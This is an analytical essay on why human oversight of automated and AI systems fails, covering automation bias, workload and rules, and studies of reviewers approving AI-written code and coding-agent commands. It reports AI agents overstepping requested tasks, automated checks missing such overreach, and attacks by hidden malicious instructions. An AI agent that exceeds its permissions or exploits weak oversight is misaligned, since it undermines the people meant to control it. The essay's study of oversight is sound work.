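Spot checks are the obvious way to notice when a reliable system gets worse, and they are cheap but slow. Checking a random 5% of outputs costs 15 cents per output. Over 10,000 outputs, a reviewer whose checks catch half of all flaws would expect to find about one flaw if the system's flaw rate is still 0.5%, and about five if it has risen to 2%. The system might have to produce most of those 10,000 outputs before she could tell the difference with any confidence. Planted errors don't solve this, because they measure how well she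 checks rather than how often the system fails.

Some errors also affect many people at once because they use the same model. If 10,000 companies each accept one output a day from a system with a 0.5% error rate, and their errors are independent, about 50 companies have a bad output on any given day. If the companies always fail together, all 10,000 have the same flaw on the same day, about once every 200 days. The average number of errors is the same, but the damage may be far worse when no company can turn to an unaffected supplier.

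Shared errors also make each check more valuable than it seems to the company paying for it. If only ten of the 10,000 companies checked, each with an independent 50% chance of catching the flaw, at least one would almost certainly catch it and could warn the others. But a company applying the rule ignores the benefit to the other 9,999, so perhaps none checks. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) examines whether the owners of AI systems spend too little on verification for a similar reason. In its model, each owner chooses how much to verify while taking prices and the general level of risk as given, so she has no reason to consider how her choice affects that risk.

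### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues normally review before merging. Human checking fell at the company as AI took over writing code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

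Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The researchers attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to individual developers' use of AI, and can't say how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment held steady at around half.

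The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. It should have risen if the missing human checks had been catching many serious flaws. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is good evidence that the company did not merge a large amount of code that broke things immediately. He and colleagues interpret it similarly, as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about flaws that take time to appear. A flaw leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and undoes the whole change instead of patching it. Reverts therefore don't capture undiscovered security holes, or code that works today but will be hard to modify in two years. The AI-written share of pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, so many of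 these changes had been in use for only a few months when the study ended.

The revert share can also fall while the number of reverts rises. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, while pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8 and bug fixes by 2.6. Some of the additional fixes may have repaired old defects that nobody previously had time for, and some may have repaired new defects that AI introduced. The researchers had no records from the company's issue tracker to show how many were of each kind.

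Automated review by AI tools rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, so the study mostly describes a company that replaced some human checks with automated ones. The AI models also improved during the same period, which could have hidden any harm from weaker human review. The results fit the view that the lost human checks weren't worth much, but they can't establish it. To do that, the company would have had to assign human review at random, then look hard for defects in both the code that got it and the code that didn't.

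### When deferring to a system is justified

A separate problem arises when a reviewer does check, finds evidence that the system is wrong, and follows the system anyway. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call this strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, the reviewer never consults the available contrary evidence.

They regard weak automation bias as a form of negligence, which can be a moral failure when the stakes are high. But they count evidence as within reach only if someone in that job could recognise it without unreasonable effort, so a reviewer whose workload makes checking practically impossible isn't biased by their definition. The checking rule goes further and would excuse her from a check that is feasible but takes slightly more effort than it is worth.

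Saving effort does not justify strong automation bias, because the reviewer has already made the effort. In one of the paper's examples, software classifies a nodule in a patient's lung as benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily, both established warning signs. She concludes that it probably isn't benign, but discharges the patient because she considers the software a better judge than herself.

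She might be right to defer to the software. If it has a much better record than she has, including on nodules like this one, her disagreement may be a sign that she is mistaken. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that an unsure person who follows a system she has good reason to trust is being rational, not biased. They reply that whether trust is calibrated depends on what the system can do, not on how confident the user feels.

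They also describe a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system was trained on data with too few gig workers, but he follows it because it has generally been accurate. They argue that he is biased, however unsure he is of his own judgment.

A supporter of the checking rule can agree that the loan officer made a mistake. He set *p* to the system's average error rate even though he knew the rate was likely to be higher for this applicant. The example shows that a good overall record doesn't justify deference in every case, but it doesn't settle whether to defer when the record does apply to the case.

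Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference "may be rational" when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at tasks that they can't verify, or can't verify in a reasonable time. Human intervention might even be undesirable in such cases. Researchers can measure whether a particular system qualifies. The paper cites an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of 560 cases, an expert dropped their own estimate for a conflicting one from the AI. This improved accuracy 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times. By that count, the experts would have done slightly better to keep their own estimates in those cases.

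The paper's deeper objection is that deference can be wrong for reasons other than accuracy. One reason is autonomy, because the radiologist who acts against her own conclusion no longer guides her actions by her own beliefs. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this doesn't apply to someone who is undecided and sincerely thinks the system knows better. But they argue that even such a person has a problem if she keeps abandoning correct judgements for wrong outputs without trusting the system any less, because she may have stopped revising her beliefs in response to evidence.

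Their other reason concerns the people a decision affects. When lives are at stake, they argue, a human should be involved so that somebody weighs the reasons in this particular case and can answer for the result. The fact that a system is usually right is a reason to trust it, but not a reason to discharge this patient. They even say that an error made through strong automation bias seems morally worse than the same error by a fully autonomous system that somebody had openly put in charge. A reviewer may still follow the system, as long as she has thought critically about its answer and made the decision her own.

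People who value human judgement in itself disagree with those who judge oversight only by its results when that judgement makes the results worse. Suppose the software alone would miss fewer cancers than the software and a radiologist who exercises her own judgement. Her judgement would then raise the patient's risk of a missed tumour, and many patients would surely prefer the more accurate diagnosis. A biopsy can show whether the radiologist or the software was right about a nodule, but no later test can show whether a prison sentence was fair or whether a military strike was worth the civilian deaths. The argument for having a human actually make the judgement is much stronger for decisions like these.

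## The view that working conditions and rules, not trust, make oversight fail

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could change a category they thought was wrong. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, reports that these advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher up. An adviser with such a manager would leave the category unchanged whether or not she trusted the algorithm.

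People who blame working conditions think many oversight failures happen because reviewers lack the time to check output, the information to judge it, the power to reject it or a reason to use that power. A reviewer without these will let bad output through whatever she thinks of the system, and teaching her to trust it less won't help.

People overseeing AI systems often lack time or information. Content moderators have seconds to judge a post that software has flagged, and a programmer who approves `python3 setup.py` sees the command but not what it will do. Overseers can also lack power. In 2020, the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

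Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how performance targets can weaken oversight even when staff have the power to object. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported, and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, they understood the system well enough to override it and could do so in theory, but their performance targets rewarded them for issuing more notices. Many processed the notices without properly reviewing them.

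The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce discrimination, and others saw recommendations from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

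The older laboratory experiments partly support this view. Workload made a large difference in the 1993 flight-simulator study, where people did well when monitoring was their only task. But poor working conditions can't explain why Skitka's students missed more events with an automated aid than without one, because both groups had the same tasks, time and accurate gauges.

### Rules that require a human

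Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents with this requirement, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. He sorted them by what the human is supposed to do.

| What the policy does | Documents | Green's objection |
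|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | An agency can escape the rule by adding a person who rubber-stamps |
| Stresses that people keep their discretion | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines the term, and the usual ingredients don't reliably improve decisions |

Human oversight usually involves the power to override the algorithm, an understanding of how it works, and attention to other evidence. Green cites research in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm's advice more even when it was wrong.

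His evidence counts against the idea that reviewers only need more power. American judges are free to ignore the scores that predict whether a defendant is dangerous, and they often do, but their overrides tend to make decisions worse. They typically detain people whom the algorithm would release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Some agencies also make it harder to override a recommendation than to approve it, by requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. Green lists this requirement as a measure that researchers should test. It may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes careful ones take longer. Suppose a caseworker has seven minutes for each of 60 cases a day, and every override takes an extra 20 minutes. Approving a recommendation adds no time that day, but three overrides would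 take an extra hour and put her eight or nine cases behind.

Green's second criticism of oversight policies is that they legitimise flawed systems. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, but allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing as long as they also used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply.

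An agency that promises human review can also defend its algorithm in two incompatible ways. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then called it only a "second opinion" when the public objected.

These examples show officials using human oversight to defend a system, but not that they would have dropped the system without that defence. Green would have needed to compare adoption decisions with and without an oversight rule to establish that, but his survey covers the wording of the rules.

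### The person who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology and the organisation behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police arrested because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the software blamed the people who had used it. The police chief said that facial recognition hadn't failed and blamed "a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that they could have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they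 had chosen to use the software.

Elish's idea explains why an organisation might keep a reviewer it does not intend to support. A reviewer with no time to check cannot catch mistakes, but the organisation can still blame her for them.

It also complicates the claim that reviewers have no reason to object, because reviewers who take the blame for bad approvals have a strong reason to check carefully. Timing probably explains why the threat of blame doesn't lead to more objections. Objecting takes time today, and the EDPS notes that people hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Blame for a bad approval comes later, if at all, because most mistakes never become a scandal. A reviewer who has seven minutes for each case also can't do much to avoid that blame.

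### The right to decide and control of the decision

An organisation can give a reviewer the right to make the final decision and still leave her with little influence over it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and depends on who has the information. A boss who knows little about the options will usually accept her subordinate's proposal if she thinks they want roughly the same thing, so the subordinate has real authority while the boss has only formal authority.

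A simplified version of their model shows when this happens. Let *B* be the value of the best choice to the boss, and let *q* be the chance that the subordinate proposes it. Any other choice is worth nothing. If she puts in enough effort to have a chance *E* of learning which choice is best, she can expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *q* × *B* − the cost of her effort

Knowing the answer for certain is therefore worth (1 − *q*) × *B* more to her than accepting the proposal blindly.

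The subordinate could also be software. A recruiter can hire any of 200 applicants, and an AI system ranks them and shows her the top three. The best applicant is worth $10,000 to her firm, and reading all 200 applications would cost $2,000 of her time. If the system's first choice is the best applicant 60% of the time, reading them all gains $4,000 on average, so she should do it. If the system is right 90% of the time, she should accept its first choice, because reading them all gains only $1,000 on average, less than it costs.

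The reviewer still has the right to hire any of the 200 applicants, but in practice the ranking determines the outcome. Comparing the three finalists carefully would restore only a little of her control, because she doesn't know who the other 197 are. An interface that hides the rest of the list can therefore take a decision away from a reviewer without changing her formal authority.

Aghion and Tirole also found that overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates, because a boss with many decisions to make can't look into each one. This has an advantage with human subordinates, who show more initiative when they don't expect their boss to overrule them. Software doesn't need that encouragement, so a company that overloads its reviewers gives up control without gaining any initiative in return.

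Trust still matters in this model. A reviewer rarely knows *q*, so she has to act on her belief about it, which is a form of trust. She may stop reading applications because her manager has halved her hours or because she has come to think more highly of the ranking. Her record of decisions could look the same in both cases.

### What a 95% agreement rate means

Spain has a well-known example of such a record. In 2007, its Interior Ministry launched VioGén, a system that estimates the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again. When a woman reports violence, a police officer answers questions about the case, and VioGén uses the answers to assign one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". Her police protection depends on that level.

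The EDPS writes that an external audit found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS adds that this may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether officers are using their own judgement.

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) took the 95% figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona rather than measuring it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also attributes it to a 2014 study. The ministry introduced a new version of the questionnaire in 2019 and set another protocol in January 2025 with the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). We therefore can't infer from the 95% figure how officers treat the current system. Eticas also reports the figure inconsistently, writing in one passage that 95% of officers left the score alone and in another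 that officers left it alone in 95% of cases.

The figure may also understate disagreement. According to Eticas, officers can raise a risk level but can't lower it. If the same rule applied in 2014, an officer who thought a level was too high would have counted as agreeing with it.

Any approval rate, even a perfectly recorded 95%, is consistent with both careful and careless review. If 5% of the levels were too low, officers could have corrected all of them, but if 20% were too low, they would have corrected at most a quarter.

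There is some evidence that officers had good reason to trust VioGén. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. It also describes a failure in 2022, when the system rated Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low risk. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. The police may have deferred to the score, or they may have assessed the same facts themselves and reached the same conclusion.

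Eticas looked for such failures in court data on women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019. Of the 126 who had gone to the police, 71 had received no protection order. Eticas counts these as cases that VioGén underrated, but it acknowledges that the data also reflect judges' decisions. The data don't record whether any officer doubted the score.

Pressure is just as plausible an explanation. Police have to reassess a low-risk case every 60 days and a high-risk case within seven, so an officer who raises a case from low to high commits colleagues to more than eight times as many reassessments. VioGén's designers also set the thresholds between levels partly to match the resources available for protection. (A shorter summary, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, goes further and says that the system gives only as many "extreme" scores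 as it can afford. The design rule alone doesn't prove that.)

The best evidence that work pressure weakens oversight comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Eticas, citing Estévez Mendoza's *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, reports that police officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. This suggests that workload matters, since the officers had no obvious reason to think better of the system at the same time. But Eticas gives no figures, and the pandemic changed much else about police work.

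The police could separate the three explanations by recording each officer's own estimate before showing the score. If the estimates nearly always matched the score, officers' agreement with it would reflect their own judgement. If the estimates often differed and officers followed the score anyway, they would be deferring to it or giving in to pressure. Pressure would be the better explanation if they abandoned their own estimates mainly on busy shifts.

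Officers aren't always blamed for VioGén errors. Estévez Mendoza discusses a September 2020 ruling in which Spain's National Court ordered the Interior Ministry to pay compensation for a miscalculated risk.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. It requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able "to remain aware" that they may rely on the system automatically or too much. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

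The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that making reviewers aware of automation bias is not enough. Their main objection is that the Act gives responsibility for addressing the bias to the wrong party, because it mentions the bias only in the provider's duties. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer determines how many cases a reviewer gets, how tired she is and what happens when she objects. The provider might only add a warning to the manual, and Parasuraman and Manzey had already found that instructions don't prevent the bias. A lighter workload could reduce it even if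 reviewers were no more aware of it.

The duty is also hard to enforce. One bad approval rarely proves automation bias, so a court would need many decisions by the same reviewer and would need to know which were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness standard of 80%. A reviewer may still look at the candidates and judge the result fair, and it would be hard to show whether she used her own judgement or simply deferred to the system.

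The duty doesn't apply if a provider decides for itself that a system in a sensitive field isn't high-risk, for example because the system only supports a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can turn that support into a decision.

They want courts and regulators to read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias, since the article requires oversight to be effective. They also point to a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Under EU data protection law, people have a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it, even when a person at the lender has the power to decide otherwise. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at who had real authority.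 An organisation could therefore meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making decisions that count as solely automated under data protection law.

### Two ways to run a missile defence system

Kahn and colleagues compare two very similar American military systems operated under different rules, the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis. Both use radar to track aircraft and missiles, and both can either wait for a person to approve a launch or fire automatically unless a person stops them.

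The Army made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, partly because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills instead of developing judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a crew member approved an attack on a wrongly identified target.

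The U.S. Navy involves several sailors in identifying a target, and its training material warns them that the equipment may fail. Yet in 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack.

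Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training shape how far its people rely on a machine, and the Patriot case supports them. The comparison doesn't show that the Navy's approach produces better oversight, because the *Vincennes* crew would have done better to believe their Aegis system. It also rests on a few incidents in two wars. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote as evidence of scepticism dates from 1991, three years after the crew shot down the airliner, so it isn't evidence of how that crew had learned to treat Aegis.

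### Why reviewers have so little time

People who blame trust can accept most of this but argue that working conditions got so bad because organisations come to trust systems too. Patriot had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, and Kahn and colleagues count that success, along with the Army's rules and training, among the reasons crews learned to trust it "without question".

A manager's trust in an AI system can weaken oversight even if the reviewers' own trust doesn't change. Suppose ten reviewers check a system's output and catch 24 of every 30 flaws. After six months without incident, their manager decides that the system is reliable and keeps only four of them. Each now has two and a half times as much to check, and together they catch nine of every 30 flaws. The four trust the system no more than before, so researchers who surveyed their attitudes would probably conclude that trust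 played no part. But the manager sees fewer reported flaws, takes this as confirmation that the system is reliable, and may cut the team again.

This is a good reply, and it means that studies of reviewers alone can underestimate the effect of trust, but it doesn't cover every case. Governments often adopt algorithms to cut costs, as Green notes, and an agency short of money may overload its staff whether or not the software works. The Polish managers who banned overrides were afraid of their superiors. The EDPS warns that organisations may also misplace their trust in the reviewer, and test a system too little because they assume a person will catch its mistakes.

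This difference affects which remedies would work. A manager who overestimates a system might give reviewers more time once she learns how often it fails, but a manager who already knows has no such reason to change anything if the mistakes don't hurt her organisation. The Detroit police chief who blamed his investigators seems to have been closer to the second kind, since Green reports that, by the chief's own account, the department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time.

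## Whether reviewers check less as they gain experience with AI

A programmer who catches fewer mistakes at five in the afternoon than at nine in the morning is probably tired. If she recovers by the next morning, she has approval fatigue, and reviewing fewer prompts in a row would help. If she catches fewer mistakes each month, even first thing in the morning, her experience with the system has changed how she reviews. The view that trust weakens oversight predicts this slower decline. Fatigue can set in whether or not she trusts the system, so it fits better with the view that working conditions matter more than trust.

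The view that checking less is sensible also predicts that people will check less over the months, but it doesn't predict that they will miss a larger number of serious mistakes. Researchers can distinguish the two views only by counting missed mistakes.

### Seven months of code reviews

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for the slower change in public records from GitHub, where programmers share code. The study followed the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that five AI coding agents, including GitHub Copilot and Devin, submitted between January and July 2025. Together, these people wrote 11,429 reviews.

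A GitHub reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes or just comment. Yu and colleagues compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. Of the reviewers, 52% approved more often in the later half, 28% approved less often and the rest did not change.

The researchers also divided each person's reviews into deciles, from earliest to latest. The rise looks about twice as large when measured this way.

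| Decile | Approved | Asked for changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 27.9% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 7.9% |
| 7 | 32.6% | 7.3% |
| 10 (latest) | 42.4% | 5.6% |

Both figures describe the same trend. The 14.5-point gap is between the first and last deciles of a person's reviews, while the 6.7-point gap is between the averages of the first and second halves. If approval rose in a straight line, the averages of the two halves would be five deciles apart and the first and last deciles would be nine apart, so the gap between the halves would be five-ninths of 14.5 points, or about 8 points. This is close to the 6.7 the researchers found.

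*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviews, describes the overall shift as small. Yu, Liu and Zhang found that approval rose gradually, and reviewers did not seem to suddenly stop being careful at any point.

Reviewers left fewer comments as they approved more. Inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first decile to 0.79 in the last. But the comments reviewers did write were about as long as before. The follow-up also found no consistent decline in the comments' range of vocabulary, references to specific code or suggested changes.

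To check whether reviewers had become more lenient towards all code, Yu and colleagues also collected reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved AI-written code less often than human-written code (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, while approval of AI-written code had risen to about 10 points above that. The follow-up describes the trend for human-written code more cautiously, as having no clear direction. Either way, general leniency doesn't explain the rise in approval of AI-written code. However, the researchers compared months rather than following the same individuals, because too few people had reviewed enough of both kinds of code.

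### Weaker checking or better code

The main gap in this evidence is that nobody measured code quality. If the share of AI-written pull requests that deserved approval rose from 28% to 42%, reviewers would have produced the same record without changing their standards. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, so the code may have improved.

Yu and colleagues offer several reasons to doubt that better code explains the rise. Pull requests did not get smaller, which suggests that reviewers weren't just getting easier ones, though a pull request can get better without getting shorter. People who had reviewed code from several agents also became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts (between 8.7 and 9.8 points). That would be a coincidence if only one agent had improved, but several can improve at once.

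The researchers also tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, and found that experience predicted approval while the date hardly mattered. This should count against the explanation that reviewers approved more because the code got better, since an update improves the agent for everyone on the same day. However, a statistical model can't reliably separate experience from the date here, because each reviewer's experience grows over time and the typical reviewer in the study had done only 17 reviews.

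A reviewer's experience with AI could also improve the code she reviews. A maintainer who gives an agent its tasks and reviews the results may learn which tasks it does well and how to describe them. Her approval rate for AI-written code alone would then rise as she gained experience, even if she read the code as closely as before.

The fall in comments, which Yu and colleagues regard as their best evidence of weaker checking, is less convincing than it sounds. They argue that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more changes but inspect them just as deeply, whereas the reviewers whose approval rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most. But better code gives even a careful reviewer less to comment on, and reviewers usually have fewer complaints about changes they approve than about those they reject. Under the checking rule, a reviewer should also inspect less if flaws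 have become rarer.

The median time between a pull request's arrival and its review rose from 3.9 hours in people's early reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is a more likely explanation than slower reading. They conclude that the whole pattern best fits "reflexive habituation under growing workload", where habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring. If they are right, working conditions were part of the cause.

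These records are good evidence that reviewers become more approving of AI-written code over several months, but they can't show whether reviewers missed more flaws. To find out, researchers would have to count defects in the approved code after it was merged, as the study of 802 developers partly did by counting reverts.

### One dangerous command

Missed errors are easier to count when researchers plant them. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the tester saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with its automated check's decisions on the same commands.

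| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. They also caught few of the check's mistakes, blocking only six of the 116 commands it allowed.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, and because it happened within one session, it doesn't show that trust had built up over months.

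Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, not the same people before and after 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the command. If it appeared after a set amount of time, anyone who had answered 50 prompts by then must have been working quickly, and might have missed the danger just as easily on the fifth prompt. Showing the command after a randomly chosen number of prompts would largely solve this problem.

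Fatigue also doesn't explain most of the failures. About 83% of the testers who saw the command early, before a long run of prompts could have tired them, approved it. Some may already have had a habit of approving everything, formed over months of using similar tools. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what it did.

The testers had little reason to read commands carefully, because they worked in an environment that the vendor had set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, although not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers would catch the same command on their own machines.

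People in artificial settings don't always approve actions so carelessly, though. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people with no professional software background to approve or deny each of 18 actions in an AI assistant's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required. The overreaching action they allowed most often was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which posed little danger. Excluding those calls, they blocked about 68%.

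Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, but they answered only 18 prompts, each of which described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. They did no coding while reviewing, much like the people in the 1993 flight simulation who only had to monitor. Seven of the 18 prompts deserved a refusal, compared with one in a whole session for Anthropic's testers. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most, but most of the differences concern the work rather than the reviewer's trust.

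Anthropic sells coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in customers thinking that manual approval is slow and ineffective. It published the study in the article announcing its switch to automated checks, where it also reported that business customers who use them produce about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic also designed the comparison and chose a clearly dangerous command, which an automated check may recognise more easily than a borderline one. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped, the check missed 17%.

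None of this makes it likely that the testers were careful. Simon Willison, a software developer who has often warned about the security of coding agents, accepted the finding on his weblog and wrote that "Confirmation fatigue is real", though he asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim to have blocked attacks by hidden malicious instructions. The experiment is strong evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command when it appears among many harmless ones. It supports the view that working conditions matter most, but it doesn't rule out trust as a cause, because Anthropic didn't report how much the testers trusted the agent.

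### From approving to interrupting

Usage data cover real projects and longer periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of their sessions. Those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

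Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step as beginners to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is roughly what the second view predicts, but part of the increase in interruptions may come from the difference in how users stop the agent. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, but with auto-approval on, she has to interrupt it. Some of the added interruptions may therefore replace refusals she would otherwise have made.

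A rough calculation suggests that greater use of auto-approval doesn't fully explain the rise in interruptions. It assumes that people's interruption rates depended only on whether auto-approval was on, and that turns were spread evenly across sessions. Doubling auto-approval from 20% to 40% of sessions would then raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns only if people interrupted 21% of turns with it on and 1% with it off. A gap that large seems unlikely, although we don't know the actual rates.

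Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and these need more correction. Not every interruption means the user caught a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as the user supplying missing technical context or corrections and 17% as a response to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. People also interrupted because they had enough help or had changed their minds.

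Anthropic also did not follow a fixed group of beginners as they became experts. Its comparison included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the results five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from their first week, and more cautious users may never have reached 750 sessions.

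Results from Anthropic's staff provide some support for the second view. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff would be expected to intervene less if the agent needed less help. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so a failed task could count as a success if both Claude and the staff overlooked the mistakes in it.

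Another of Anthropic's results is harder to reconcile with the idea that people focus their checking where errors are likely. In a sample of individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This may be because approving every step of a long task is impractical. Claude Code users did interrupt more often on complex tasks, so at least some people pay more attention when the work is difficult.

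### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. The rate of rejected plans suggests that users have not come to trust the agent so much that they defer to it on everything.

A plan is easier to review than a long series of commands. The user sees it once, in ordinary language, and can redirect the work before the agent starts. A permission prompt interrupts work she has already requested, and she may not understand the command well.

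But the 39% doesn't show that people review plans well. A user can reject a sound plan because she would have done the job differently. Plans may also contain more problems than individual commands do. Neither rate measures how many bad plans or commands people missed.

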